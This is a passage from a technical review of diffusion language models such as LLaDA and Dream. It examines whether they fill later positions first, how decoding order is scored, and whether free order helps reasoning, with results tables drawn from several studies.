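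LLaDA's accuracy may also have had less room to fall. Its GSM8K score in this test is well below what it reaches with blocks of 32, perhaps because the model again committed end-of-text tokens too early.

### When the model fills in the answer

Yu and colleagues explain LLaDA's robustness by its decoding rule. A hard answer is uncertain until the model has written some of the working, so confidence-based decoding postpones it without any instruction to reason first. On ReasonOrderQA, LLaDA's average confidence in the answer tokens fell from about 0.99 on the easiest formula to 0.55 on the hardest. The table shows the average pass, out of 256, at which LLaDA finished filling in the answer when the answer had to come first in the output.

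| Formula | Share of problems | Forced left to right | Confidence-based | Accuracy, confidence-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 24% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 99% |
| X + Y − Z | 39% | 10.1 | 12.8 | about 55% |
| (X + Y) × Z | 26% | 11.9 | 63.1 | about 35% |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 11% | 13.4 | 203.1 | 1% |

Suppose the hidden numbers are 12, 30 and 5, and the formula is (X + Y) × Z. A model that postpones the answer can first write "12 + 30 = 42" in the lower part of the canvas. Later passes attend to the 42, so the answer at the top needs only one multiplication. The model doesn't have to foresee the reasoning, because it has already written it. This is ordinary step-by-step working, except that the steps appear below the answer.

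LLaDA can't have worked this way in the first two rows, though. It commits one token per pass, and the answer section alone takes about ten passes, as the left-to-right column shows. With confidence-based decoding, LLaDA finished the answer at pass 10.1 on the easiest problems, so it had committed almost no other tokens by then. It must have found the three numbers and added them within the network, as a next-token model would have to. The same is largely true of the second row, and these two levels make up 63% of the problems.

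The third row fits the explanation better. Accuracy in that row rose from about 25% at pass 20 to 35% by the end. On MATH problems the delay was smaller. LLaDA finished the answer at pass 49 on the two easiest levels and between passes 68 and 73 on the others, compared with passes 12 to 14 when it was forced to write left to right.

Comparing the decoding rules also suggests that LLaDA's robustness comes only partly from postponing the answer. LLaDA still lost far less accuracy than Qwen when forced to write left to right. Latent tokens, which helped AR-MTP solve puzzles from left to right, may have helped here too, although LLaDA and Qwen also differ in their training. Random order was slightly more robust, in relative terms, than choosing the most probable token. This makes sense because random order ignores the answer's position and on average leaves much of the answer until later. Choosing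 by confidence raised accuracy in both layouts, but a model can be order-robust without it.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes answers that depend on the written reasoning from answers that the model reaches directly from the prompt. A next-token model that answers first can only reach its answer directly from the prompt, so its explanation can't have influenced the answer. A diffusion model could do either. To find out which, someone could change a number in the working on the canvas, for example from 42 to 43, just before the model fills in the answer, and see whether the answer changes with it. Yu and colleagues measured timing and accuracy but did not run this test.

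### Where postponing the answer fails

On the hardest formula, LLaDA solved only one of 109 problems, so the average of 203 passes, the clearest sign of postponement in the results, comes almost entirely from wrong answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that these problems exceed LLaDA's ability whatever the order. Qwen, a model of similar size, solved some of them when it reasoned first. It scored 91.8%, so even if it got all 891 easier problems right, it must have solved at least 27 of the hardest ones.

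A long delay can also mean that the problem is hard for the model. On the third formula, LLaDA committed its correct answers at about pass 30 on average, well before the overall average of 63. Harder numbers probably caused both the delay and the errors, so the timing alone doesn't show that waiting longer would reduce accuracy.

On X + Y − Z, LLaDA commits to an answer early and can't correct it once the working appears. Accuracy hardly improved after pass 20. Yu and colleagues suggest that finding the numbers and combining them are about equally hard in this task, so the decoding rule can't use confidence to choose which to do first.

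Longer canvases made this worse. Yu and colleagues measured how many passes LLaDA needed before its predictions for the retrieval section, which lists the hidden numbers, were nearly all correct. With 64 output positions, it needed between 4 and 11 passes. With 256, it needed 87 passes on the easiest formula, 49 on the second, 63 on the third and 20 on the hardest. Accuracy was also lower on the longer canvas. This is a problem for a model that reasons in writing, since harder problems need more output positions.

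### Delaying the answer on purpose

In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether answering later improves the answer. They turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice questions with four numerical options and reserved 280 positions for reasoning, followed by one for the letter of the answer. Although the letter came last in the text, the models filled it in almost immediately, LLaDA after about 2% of the passes and Dream after less than 1%.

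Yeom and colleagues then blocked the answer position until pass 140, about halfway through. As a control, they instead blocked a reasoning token that the model would have filled at about the same time as the answer. LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA trained further on human preferences.

| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
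| Dream | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped all three models, but delaying a reasoning token, the control, made little difference. This is good evidence that these models answer better once they have written some of their reasoning. The answer may be an unusually influential token, though, and the control doesn't rule out that delaying other influential tokens would also help.

Without a delay, LLaDA chose the right option 86.7% of the time with almost no reasoning on the canvas, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the wrong options may have been easy to rule out because they were answers to other questions, but the model clearly did much of its reasoning inside the network. Delaying the answer removed about a quarter of LLaDA's remaining errors and a third of Dream's.

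The immediate answers show that confidence-based decoding doesn't reliably put reasoning first. Even on MATH problems where the answer came last in the text, with a canvas of 512 positions, LLaDA committed the answer before at least half of the reasoning in 73.9% of responses. If LLaDA often answers early even when asked to reason first, moving the answer to the top changes little about how much reasoning precedes it. LLaDA's accuracy could therefore be stable across the two layouts either because it reasons first in both or because it answers early in both.

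The two studies differ too much to say how far this explains the results of Yu and colleagues. Yeom and colleagues, for instance, suppressed early end-of-text tokens. They found that longer canvases made early answers less common. In LLaDA, the share of reasoning written after the answer fell from 80% with 256 positions to 2% with 1,024. Yu and colleagues found that longer canvases hurt, but they compared 64 positions with 256 on a different task.

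Developers can force the model to postpone its answer instead of relying on confidence to delay it. The decoding method in *Thinking Inside the Mask* (2025) keeps every answer token masked while the model writes its reasoning, and moves on to the answer once the model's average confidence in the answer tokens is high enough.

### Why Dream falls in between

Dream lost about 46 points on GSM8K, 11 on MATH and 16 on ReasonOrderQA. This places it between Qwen and LLaDA, which Yu and colleagues attribute to its origin as a next-token model. Their explanation fits the evidence that Dream inherited other features from Qwen, but the comparison includes only one model of each kind, so differences in training data could also be responsible.

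Yeom and colleagues found that when Dream solved MATH problems with the reasoning first, it wrote only 1% to 2% of the reasoning after the answer. If Dream tends to follow the order of the text, it would do well with the reasoning first and lose accuracy when the answer moves to the top. But the format can evidently override this inherited tendency, because Dream filled in the reserved multiple-choice answer almost at once.

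### Completing a poem backwards

Nie and colleagues tested another way of using later text to produce earlier text. They gave a model one line from each of 496 pairs of adjacent lines in famous Chinese poems and asked for either the next line or the previous one.

| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA | 48.8% | 42.4% |

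In one example, the given line says that only voices can be heard. LLaDA correctly supplied the line before it, which says that nobody can be seen on the empty mountain, while GPT-4o gave a wrong line. LLaDA was the best of the three models at supplying the previous line, but it beat Qwen by only 4.4 points. Its forward and backward scores are close mainly because it was much worse than the other two at supplying the next line.

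LLaDA's result probably comes from masked training, which also teaches the model to predict an earlier line from a later one. Decoding order can't explain the result, because every model had the later line in its prompt and wrote the earlier line after it.

A model that learns a fact in one direction often can't recall it in the other, a failure known as the reversal curse. Masked training reduces this problem, but *DiffER* (2026) found that LLaDA and Dream were still susceptible, and listed imbalanced training data as one cause. For example, if nearly every text names a poem before its author, a model is rarely trained to go from the author to the poem.

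## Do large diffusion models in practice fill later positions first?

LLaDA and Dream can fill a late position first, as they did with the answer letter in Yeom and colleagues' multiple-choice test, but that test reserved a position for the letter. When large diffusion models lay out a response themselves, they mostly fill positions from left to right, though they often fill neighbouring words out of order.

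### Scoring a decoding order

Gong and colleagues introduced a score called AR-ness in 2025 with DiffuCoder, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model for code. It measures how closely a decoding order follows left-to-right order. Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *dQwen3.5*, use a version that compares pairs of positions. Let d_k be the pass on which the program fills position k. Then:

Local AR-ness = (number of k with d_k < d_(k+1)) / (number of k with d_k ≠ d_(k+1))

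Global AR-ness = (number of pairs i < j with d_i < d_j) / (number of pairs i < j with d_i ≠ d_j)

Local AR-ness is the share of pairs of neighbouring positions in which the left one is filled first, and global AR-ness is the same share over all pairs. Pairs filled on the same pass don't count. Strict left-to-right order scores 1 on both, and random order scores 0.5 on average.

The invented decoding order for the Lima sentence can serve as an example:

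| Word | Lima | is | the | capital | of | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Pass | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Three of the five neighbouring pairs are filled in order (Lima–is, is–the and capital–of), so local AR-ness is 0.6. Only 6 of the 15 possible pairs are filled in order, because "Peru" is filled first and "capital of" is filled before "is the", so global AR-ness is 0.4.

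*Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (Hou and Kwok, 2026) uses DiffuCoder's original version, which counts passes instead of pairs. Local AR-ness@k is the share of passes that continue a run of k consecutive positions filled one after another. Global AR-ness@k is the share of passes that fill one of the k leftmost unfilled positions. At k = 1, the Lima order scores 2/6 locally (passes 4 and 6) and 3/6 globally (passes 2, 5 and 6). Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, because a random order on 256 positions averages 0.5 on the pairwise score but about 0.02 on global AR-ness@1.

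### What current models score

Xue and colleagues recorded decoding orders on the 164 HumanEval problems, using models without instruction tuning and a canvas of 256 positions. The program always committed the most confident predictions. Each cell in the table gives local AR-ness, then global AR-ness.

| Model | Whole canvas, one token per pass | Whole canvas, two tokens per pass | Blocks of 16, one token per pass |
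|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 0.63 / 0.93 | 0.62 / 0.92 | 0.68 / 0.99 |
| Dream-7B | 0.64 / 0.88 | 0.62 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.99 |
| Dream-Coder-7B | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.61 / 0.93 | 0.69 / 0.99 |
| dQwen3.5-9B | 0.64 / 0.97 | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.69 / 0.99 |

Dream-Coder is a programming model related to Dream. The Xue team made dQwen3.5-9B from the next-token model Qwen3.5. Information still flows only from left to right in three quarters of dQwen3.5-9B's sequence-processing layers.

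LLaDA's local score on the whole canvas is close to the Lima example's, but its global score is far higher. LLaDA often fills a word before its left neighbour, but rarely fills the end of a program before the beginning.

A model with a global AR-ness score of 0.93 could still make a few long jumps. A canvas of 256 positions has 32,640 pairs. If a model filled the last position first and then wrote everything else strictly from left to right, only 255 pairs would be reversed, and the score would fall by less than 0.01. A plan might need only one or two tokens placed far ahead of the rest, such as a rhyme word or an answer, and these would barely change the average.

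Padding also affects the score. HumanEval programs are short, and Xue and colleagues chose 256 positions because the score on a longer canvas would mostly have reflected padding. Even with 256 positions, if a model finishes a 100-token program before filling the remaining 156 positions, every pair with one position in each part counts as left to right, whatever order the model used within the program.

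This makes it hard to say whether LLaDA or Dream is more sequential. LLaDA has the higher global score on the whole canvas, but Dream scores slightly higher on both measures in blocks of 16. Dream also looks more sequential in Yeom and colleagues' results on MATH, where it wrote nearly all of its reasoning before the answer, while LLaDA usually answered early.

These studies measure different things. The result on MATH depends on when the model fills in the answer, which would hardly affect global AR-ness. Instruction tuning also matters, because the tuned LLaDA produces end-of-text tokens early, which would lower its global score. *From Interface to Inference* reports that Gong and colleagues also found that AR-ness depends on training and decoding choices, and that a higher sampling temperature makes the order more varied. A ranking of the two models therefore holds only for a particular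 version, task, canvas and decoding rule.

### How much freedom a block leaves

Blocks raise global AR-ness before the model has chosen anything. If a canvas of L positions consists of blocks of B, only pairs within the same block can be out of order, and these make up (B − 1)/(L − 1) of all pairs. For a canvas of 256 positions, this gives:

| Block size | Global AR-ness if every block fills backwards | Average if every block fills at random |
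|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.971 |
| 32 | 0.878 | 0.939 |
| 256 | 0 | 0.5 |

So a score of 0.99 in blocks of 16 is not very informative by itself. LLaDA's 0.990 implies that about 17% of the pairs within its blocks are reversed, compared with 50% for random order, so it is mostly sequential even within blocks, where the order is unconstrained. Its score of 0.93 on the whole canvas is about what the table gives for random filling within blocks of 32.

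Most large diffusion models now have no more freedom than this. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap* reports that block sizes commonly range from 4 to 32 tokens. The three recent models that Hou and Kwok tested, SDAR 8B, Fast-dLLM v2 7B and LLaDA2.1-Mini 16B, all use blocks of 32 tokens by default, and Fast-dLLM v2 divides each block into sub-blocks of 8.

A model can jump ahead by at most 31 positions in a block of 32, and by at most 7 in a sub-block of 8. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme word came on average 8 tokens after the line break. A model with sub-blocks of 8 would usually have to write the start of such a line before placing the rhyme. A model with blocks of 32 could place the rhyme first if the whole line fell within one block, but it couldn't start from the end of a long paragraph.

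DiffusionGemma's canvas of 256 positions gives it more room to fill later positions first. But it can replace tokens it has already accepted, so measuring its AR-ness would first require a rule for when a position counts as filled.

### Does block training strengthen the tendency?

Hou and Kwok found that SDAR, which trained on blocks, generates in a somewhat more left-to-right order than LLaDA, which trained on whole texts. Both models wrote HumanEval programs in blocks of 32 tokens, committing the most confident token on each pass. SDAR filled the same position as strict left-to-right order would (position 10 on pass 10, for example) on 39% of passes, and LLaDA did so on 27%. SDAR was within two positions of that order on 75% of passes, and LLaDA on 70%. A random order would give about 3% for exact matches and 15% for matches within two positions.

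The models differed more when Hou and Kwok forced them to fill the leftmost position every time. SDAR did best under this rule, solving 79.3% of HumanEval problems with a single attempt (pass@1), compared with 77.4% under the best of three confidence rules. LLaDA did worst under it, scoring 4.2 points below two of the confidence rules. HumanEval has 164 problems, so these gaps are only about three and seven problems, which is weak evidence on its own. But strict left-to-right order also gave all three block models their best average over eight scores from tests of programming, mathematics, instruction following and general reasoning.

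| Model | HumanEval, most confident first | HumanEval, strict left to right | Average, most confident first | Average, strict left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | 65.9 | 72.0 | 62.5 | 66.8 |
| SDAR 8B | 75.0 | 79.3 | 70.8 | 73.6 |
| LLaDA2.1-Mini 16B | 75.0 | 87.8 | 80.4 | 84.5 |

These models can keep most of their speed without being free to fill positions in any order. Starting from the left, Hou and Kwok's decoding method commits the longest run of tokens whose predictions all pass a confidence threshold. Its average scores were within 0.6 points of those from decoding strictly one token at a time, and it ran up to 3.6 times faster.

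They say block models suit left-to-right decoding because the models began as next-token models and received comparatively little diffusion training. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, was trained on 18 trillion tokens, and converting it into Fast-dLLM v2 took only 1 billion more.

The other reason is that block training more often shows the network the inputs it meets in left-to-right writing. Suppose the first k positions of a block of B are visible and the rest are masked. Random masking produces exactly this pattern with probability

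P = 1 / [(B + 1) · C(B, k)]

where C(B, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions from B. In a block of 32, this is about 3% at k = 0 and about 5 in 100 billion at k = 15. For a model like LLaDA, the whole text takes the place of the block. With 1,024 positions, the probability halfway through is about 10^−310, so training will never produce that input.

Within a block, random masking gives every pattern with k visible positions the same probability, so left-to-right order has no advantage over any other. Block training adds a left-to-right order between blocks, since all earlier blocks are visible and later ones don't exist. Hou and Kwok also calculate how closely the average training input matches the left-to-right pattern. The match is 0.5 in the first block, the same as for LLaDA, and rises to 0.75 in the second and 0.95 in the tenth, entirely because of the finished blocks.

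A likely remaining reason for the models' preference within a block is that they started as next-token models. LLaDA differs from SDAR in both its starting weights and its use of blocks, so testing a block model trained from scratch would help separate the effects of the two.

### Different orders, similar programs

Kim and colleagues looked at the finished programs to see whether free choice of order leads to different solutions. They used Python's parser to turn each program into a tree, with nodes for parts such as loops, conditions and return statements. The similarity of two trees is

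Similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one tree into the other) / (nodes in the larger tree)

If two programs have trees of 20 nodes and differ only in that one has a plus sign where the other has a minus, their similarity is 0.95. Variable names don't affect the score.

For each problem, they generated 32 programs strictly from left to right, 32 in random order, and one with each confidence rule. They then compared each of the other programs with the most similar left-to-right program. The table shows the average similarity for programs that passed the tests, with confidence measured by the probability of the top token. All four models were instruction-tuned.

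| Model and test | Confidence-based order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, HumanEval | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Dream, HumanEval | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| DiffuCoder, HumanEval | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench v6 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The models can write correct programs in random order that differ from those they write from left to right. With confidence-based order, they mostly write programs like the left-to-right ones. The similarity is lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, perhaps because longer programs can differ in more ways.

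However, similar programs don't prove similar decoding orders, since order wouldn't affect what a model with perfect predictions writes. Kim and colleagues also don't report how similar the left-to-right programs are to one another, so we don't know how much similarity to expect if order had no effect. The AR-ness scores are more direct evidence about order. The program comparison shows that when the models do depart from left-to-right order, the design of the solution seldom changes.

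Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when the order was learned. They tested dUltra, a version of LLaDA with a component trained by reinforcement learning to choose which positions to fill. Its correct HumanEval programs had a similarity of 0.97 to left-to-right ones, compared with 0.86 for random order. But dUltra's developers trained that component to make decoding faster without losing accuracy, so the training didn't specifically reward unusual orders.

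### Knowing what to write but not where

Kim and colleagues attribute the left-to-right tendency to positional uncertainty, where a model can predict what should appear but not where. Suppose a model is writing a function that checks whether a list contains a negative number. It may be clear from the start that the function must return False if the loop finds none. But the position of "False" depends on the number of tokens in the loop, which the model hasn't written yet.

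To measure this, they add up the probability of a token v over all unfilled positions, which gives its aggregate mass:

m(v) = Σ p(v at position i), summed over the unfilled positions i

The localisation score is the largest share of that mass at any one position:

LOC(v) = max over i of p(v at position i) / m(v)

With invented numbers for the example, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Probability at each possible position | m | LOC |
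|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.30, 0.30, 0.25, 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| for | 0.90, 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The model predicts that "for" and "False" will each appear once. Confidence-based decoding compares probabilities at individual positions, so it commits "for" at 0.90 and leaves "False", whose probability is split among several positions, until later. Once the loop is written, only one position for "False" remains plausible, and its probability at that position can rise close to 1. By then the model has written the function more or less from left to right.

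Kim and colleagues calculated aggregate mass and localisation scores for Dream, DiffuCoder and LLaDA while the models wrote programs. At each point they analysed, they identified the two tokens with the greatest aggregate mass. Many of these had low localisation scores, and the models left them unfilled. The tokens that the models committed tended to have less mass and higher localisation.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. A token's aggregate mass is its expected count across the unfilled positions, according to the model's probabilities. If ten line breaks are still missing and the model assigns each a probability of 1 in its correct position, the line break has a mass of 10 and a localisation score (LOC) of only 0.1. Since no probability exceeds 1, the LOC of a token with mass m cannot exceed 1/m. The tokens with the greatest mass are therefore likely to be common ones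 with low localisation, even when their predicted positions are certain. A cleaner test would use only tokens with an expected count of one, like "False" in the example.

Experiments that fix the answer's position give better support. When Li and colleagues put "Answer:" at a set place near the end of the canvas, LLaDA's predictions contained the right GSM8K answer much sooner. The answer letter in Yeom and colleagues' test also had a fixed position, and the models filled it early. But the fixed position may not be the only reason, because it is easier to be confident about a choice among four letters than about most words.

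### Letting words move

If the fixed canvas causes the problem, the problem should be smaller in a model that can insert new positions. Kim and colleagues tested this with FlexMDM, an insertion-based diffusion model. In training, they mask some tokens and delete others. The network learns to predict the masked tokens and to estimate how many tokens are missing from each gap. At generation time, the model starts with an empty sequence and alternates between inserting blank positions and filling blanks with tokens.

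Such a model could begin the Lima sentence by committing to "Peru" alone, without fixing the word's position. Later insertions might push it to position 6, or to position 3 if the sentence becomes "Lima is Peru's capital".

Kim and colleagues made a 7-billion-parameter FlexMDM by training Dream-Coder further on about 2.6 million Python examples. They measured how often the new model left a block of code unfinished, worked on a neighbouring block and came back. On HumanEval, this happened for about 47% of blocks at branching points in the program, not counting any test code the model added. The figure for Dream-Coder was about 7%.

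Much of this difference comes from the insertion procedure. FlexMDM adds unfilled positions a few at a time, spread across the eventual program. Even if it always filled the leftmost unfilled position, later insertions would take it back to earlier parts of the program. The result shows that insertion changes the order of writing, but not that the model has found a better order.

The effect on accuracy is mixed. Pass@16 is the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts passes the tests.

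| Test | FlexMDM, pass@1 | Dream-Coder, pass@1 | FlexMDM, pass@16 | Dream-Coder, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 50.7 | 58.7 | 92.1 | 90.9 |
| MBPP | 64.7 | 64.5 | 91.3 | 92.9 |

FlexMDM's lead at 16 attempts on HumanEval is two problems out of 164. FlexMDM also had extra training and used different sampling temperatures, and Kim and colleagues don't compare it with a Dream-Coder trained further on the same examples without insertion. These scores are therefore weak evidence about whether insertion helps.

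Their other remedy, LatentMDM, keeps a fixed number of places but fills each with a whole line of code instead of a token. An encoder turns each line into a vector, called a latent, and a diffusion model predicts latents for the missing lines. On each pass, a small next-token decoder drafts every missing line from its latent. LatentMDM commits the draft with the highest average log-probability per token and encodes it so that the next predictions can use it.

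Kim and colleagues trained a LatentMDM with 125 million parameters to solve school mathematics problems by writing short Python programs. On GSM8K, generating the highest-confidence line first beat both left-to-right and random order by more than 6%. All three orders used the same trained model, so the gain comes from the choice of order. With equal running time, LatentMDM also beat the other models they trained, including a next-token model, by 5.5%.

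This is the opposite of what Hou and Kwok found for tokens, where strict order was best for all three block models. Whole lines may be a better unit for choosing an order, since each draft is already coherent. Some positional uncertainty remains, because the model still has to decide which of up to 16 places should hold the return statement, but it has far fewer places to choose from than a model that works with single tokens. The result comes from one small model and one kind of problem, so it is too early to say whether it carries over to large models or to prose.

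### Does the text itself run from left to right?

The rival explanation is that diffusion models learn a left-to-right habit from their training text. Xue and colleagues point out that people write and read language in that direction, and that most of the information useful for predicting a word lies in the words just before it. They suggest that only a few later words, which they call anchors, matter for what comes earlier. If A is the set of anchor positions, the text would factorise as

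p(x) = p(x_A) · ∏ p(x_i | x_<i, x_A), with the product over all positions i outside A

A model could place a rhyme word first as an anchor, then write the rest of the line from left to right. Xue and colleagues suggest this may explain why dQwen3.5 works well with so few bidirectional layers, but they don't present it as a description of how models decode. Measured decoding orders don't follow this pattern closely. If they did, local AR-ness would be near 1, but it is 0.64. Global AR-ness can't show whether models place anchors early, because a few anchors would barely affect it.

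LLaDA provides some support for the training-text explanation. It was never a next-token model, yet its global AR-ness is 0.93, so its left-to-right tendency must come from the text or the decoding procedure. A converted model's score doesn't depend only on the next-token model it came from. Xue and colleagues tested two conversions of the next-token model Qwen3-1.7B, which differed in training data and in the amount of training after conversion. CoDA, from another team, had a global AR-ness of 0.93, and their own conversion had 0.97.

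Kim and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete because Python programs often have no single natural order, yet the models still write them from left to right. This objection is only partly convincing, because models train on finished files, regardless of the order in which programmers wrote them. In those files, a variable usually gets its value before another line uses it, and the first word of a line limits what can follow. Code can therefore be easier to predict from left to right.

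The two explanations can both be true. At the start, the only visible text is the prompt, on the left. The positions next to it are the easiest to predict, because the preceding words give the most information about them and because there is little doubt about where the next word goes. When something else determines the word at a later position, models start elsewhere, as Trainin and colleagues' small diffusion model did when the prompt named the middle node of a path.

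Moving the known text could help separate the causes. Suppose a model is given the last paragraph of a story at the right-hand end of the canvas and has to write what comes before it. If the model mainly fills positions next to existing text, it should often work backwards from that paragraph. If it has learned that language runs from left to right, it should still begin at the far left, where the known text gives it the least information.

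## Does freedom of order improve reasoning?

Large diffusion models can generate text in any order, but they mostly write from left to right. Whether departing from that order helps them reason depends partly on how many attempts they get. In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni and colleagues found that free order often matches or beats strict left-to-right order on a single attempt, but that left-to-right order solves more problems over many attempts.

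### One attempt or many

Ni and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. If a model writes n answers and c of them are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where the fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%. Someone who wants one answer cares about pass@1. Larger values of k matter for reinforcement learning, which can only reward correct answers that the model produces itself.

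Ni and colleagues tested LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream. They ran each model with the same weights in free order and left-to-right order, using confidence-based decoding in blocks of 32 for free order. The table shows LLaDA's results in percent. MATH-500 is a set of 500 MATH problems.

| Test | Free order, 1 attempt | Left to right, 1 attempt | Free order, 128 attempts | Left to right, 128 attempts |
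|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| MATH-500 | 30.4 | 27.9 | 71.4 | 75.6 |
| HumanEval | 40.5 | 34.5 | 67.1 | 83.0 |
| MBPP | 40.7 | 34.9 | 67.1 | 78.7 |

Free order scores higher on all four tests with one attempt per problem, but lower on all four with 128. This reversal can happen when one method gives more varied answers. For example, a decoder that always solves the same 40 problems out of 100 and never solves the others scores 40% however many attempts it gets. A decoder with a 40% chance of solving each of 80 problems, and no chance on the other 20, averages 32% with one attempt but close to 80% with 128.

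Ni and colleagues gave LLaDA 1,024 attempts at each HumanEval problem to test whether free order finds solutions that left-to-right order misses. The model solved 35 of the 164 problems (21.3%) only in left-to-right order and one (0.6%) only in free order. They also varied the block size on HumanEval, and pass@k fell as the blocks grew for k = 8, 32 and 128.

### When "Therefore" comes last

Ni and colleagues explain the loss by what free order does to words such as "Therefore". Suppose a model is working on this solution:

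The bag holds 12 red marbles and 8 blue ones. □ there are 20 marbles in total.

A model that writes from left to right must fill the blank before writing the text that follows. It might choose "Therefore", "Since", "However" or "Let" with equal probability, an entropy of 2 bits, and each would take the solution in a different direction. Over many attempts, the model would try all four.

With confidence-based decoding, the model skips the uncertain position and may first write "there are 20 marbles in total". When it returns to the blank, "Therefore" might have a probability of 97%, with the entropy down to about 0.2 bits. The word now only connects two finished statements, so the model no longer explores the other directions. Ni and colleagues call this entropy degradation.

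On MATH-500, LLaDA most often skipped connectives such as "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since". Their entropy when LLaDA filled them was much lower in free order than in left-to-right order, although the average entropy over all tokens was about the same in both. This shows that the surrounding text had nearly determined the connectives by the time LLaDA filled them, but not that the model solved fewer problems for that reason. The similar average also suggests that some of the uncertainty may have moved to other words.

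Adding randomness by raising the sampling temperature, the usual method, did not close the gap. Sampling at temperature T replaces each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T), so a higher T makes unlikely tokens more common. On HumanEval, the best temperature was higher for free order than for left-to-right order, but free order's best result was still below the best left-to-right result.

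### The decoding rule may be at fault

Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* that most of the loss comes from the rule that determines which tokens to keep. Under the standard rule, which Ni and colleagues used, the program draws a tentative token at every unfilled position and keeps the one with the highest probability. Jeon and colleagues compare this with a rule under which the program first picks the position where the model is most confident, then draws a token there and keeps it whatever it is. Researchers have called both rules "confidence-based". They give the same result when the program always takes the most likely token, but not when it samples.

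Suppose ten positions are unfilled, and at each the most likely token has a probability of 50%. If the program picks the position first, it commits a less likely token half the time. Under the standard rule, a less likely token survives only if all ten draws miss the top token, which has a probability of 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. In general, if the top token has probability c at each of m positions, the chances of committing another token are:

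- position first: 1 − c
- standard rule: (1 − c)^m

The standard rule therefore discards most of the variety that sampling is meant to add. The formula assumes identical, independent positions, which real text doesn't have, but Jeon and colleagues saw the same effect in LLaDA. Under the standard rule, it kept committing the most likely token at the chosen position even as they raised the temperature. This could explain why a higher temperature didn't fix the problems with free order.

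When the position was picked first, pass@k for LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 became comparable to left-to-right decoding. The new rule still favours confident positions and can postpone a word like "Therefore", so postponement can't be the main cause of the drop in pass@k in these models. Ni and colleagues saw the same drop in Dream, where the explanation also needs testing.

The rest of the evidence fits this account fairly well. In blocks of 32, LLaDA stays within two positions of left-to-right order on most passes, so order alone is unlikely to explain its 16-point loss on HumanEval. Larger blocks give the model more freedom, but they also increase m, so the block-size results fit either explanation. Ni and colleagues also tried ranking positions by entropy or by the gap between the top two tokens. These measures normally don't depend on which token the program has drawn, so they should avoid most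 of the filtering. Both improved coverage over many attempts, but neither matched left-to-right order, so order may still account for part of the loss.

A completely random order, which has no such filter, is an unfair test of whether freedom of order improves reasoning. With random order, the model scored only 12.4% pass@1 on HumanEval because it often had to fill a position before generating the text around it. One of its solutions to a word problem contained formulas with missing numbers and stray operators.

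Free order can even increase variety if the program starts with the most uncertain position. Jeon and colleagues do this in entropy-guided initialisation, then return to filling the most confident positions first. This one change raised pass@k above that of left-to-right decoding. In the marble problem, it would be like choosing between "Therefore" and "However" before writing anything else.

*LogicDiff* (2026) offers a different defence, arguing that the trap mainly affects models given no worked examples. Examples in the prompt show the model how to lay out its reasoning, and confidence-based decoding then tends to produce the steps in a sensible order. The paper's own method imposes a logical order during decoding, which helps when the prompt has no examples but is redundant, and occasionally harmful, when it does. This defence concerns getting the steps in the right order, whereas Jeon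 and colleagues address the variety of the answers.

### Training on left-to-right answers

Ni and colleagues also used left-to-right order for reinforcement learning. Their method, JustGRPO, applies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common technique for next-token models. For each problem, the model writes 16 answers and a checker gives each one a reward r. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

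A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to learn from the comparison, so varied answers are valuable here.

The calculation also needs the probability of each answer. In free order, the model could have produced the same 256 tokens in 256! different orders, which are too many to sum over, so earlier methods for diffusion models approximate the probability. If the model always writes from left to right, the chain rule gives the exact probability, although a diffusion model has to run once per token to calculate it.

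JustGRPO raised LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K from 78.6% to 89.1%. Three earlier methods reached 83.8%, 84.7% and 86.9% when Ni and colleagues reran them with similar settings. After training, the model could still fill several positions per pass. On MBPP, its lead over the original LLaDA grew from 10.6 points at one token per pass to 25.5 points at about five.

Ni and colleagues measured the 89.1% after they went back to confidence-based decoding in blocks of 32, always taking the most likely token, so it isn't a score for left-to-right writing. The result shows that a diffusion model can learn from answers it wrote left to right and keep the benefit when it chooses its own order. It doesn't show that free order held the earlier methods back, because their approximations could also have done so. A control trained with one fixed random order reached only 82.2%, but random order was already a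 poor way to generate text.

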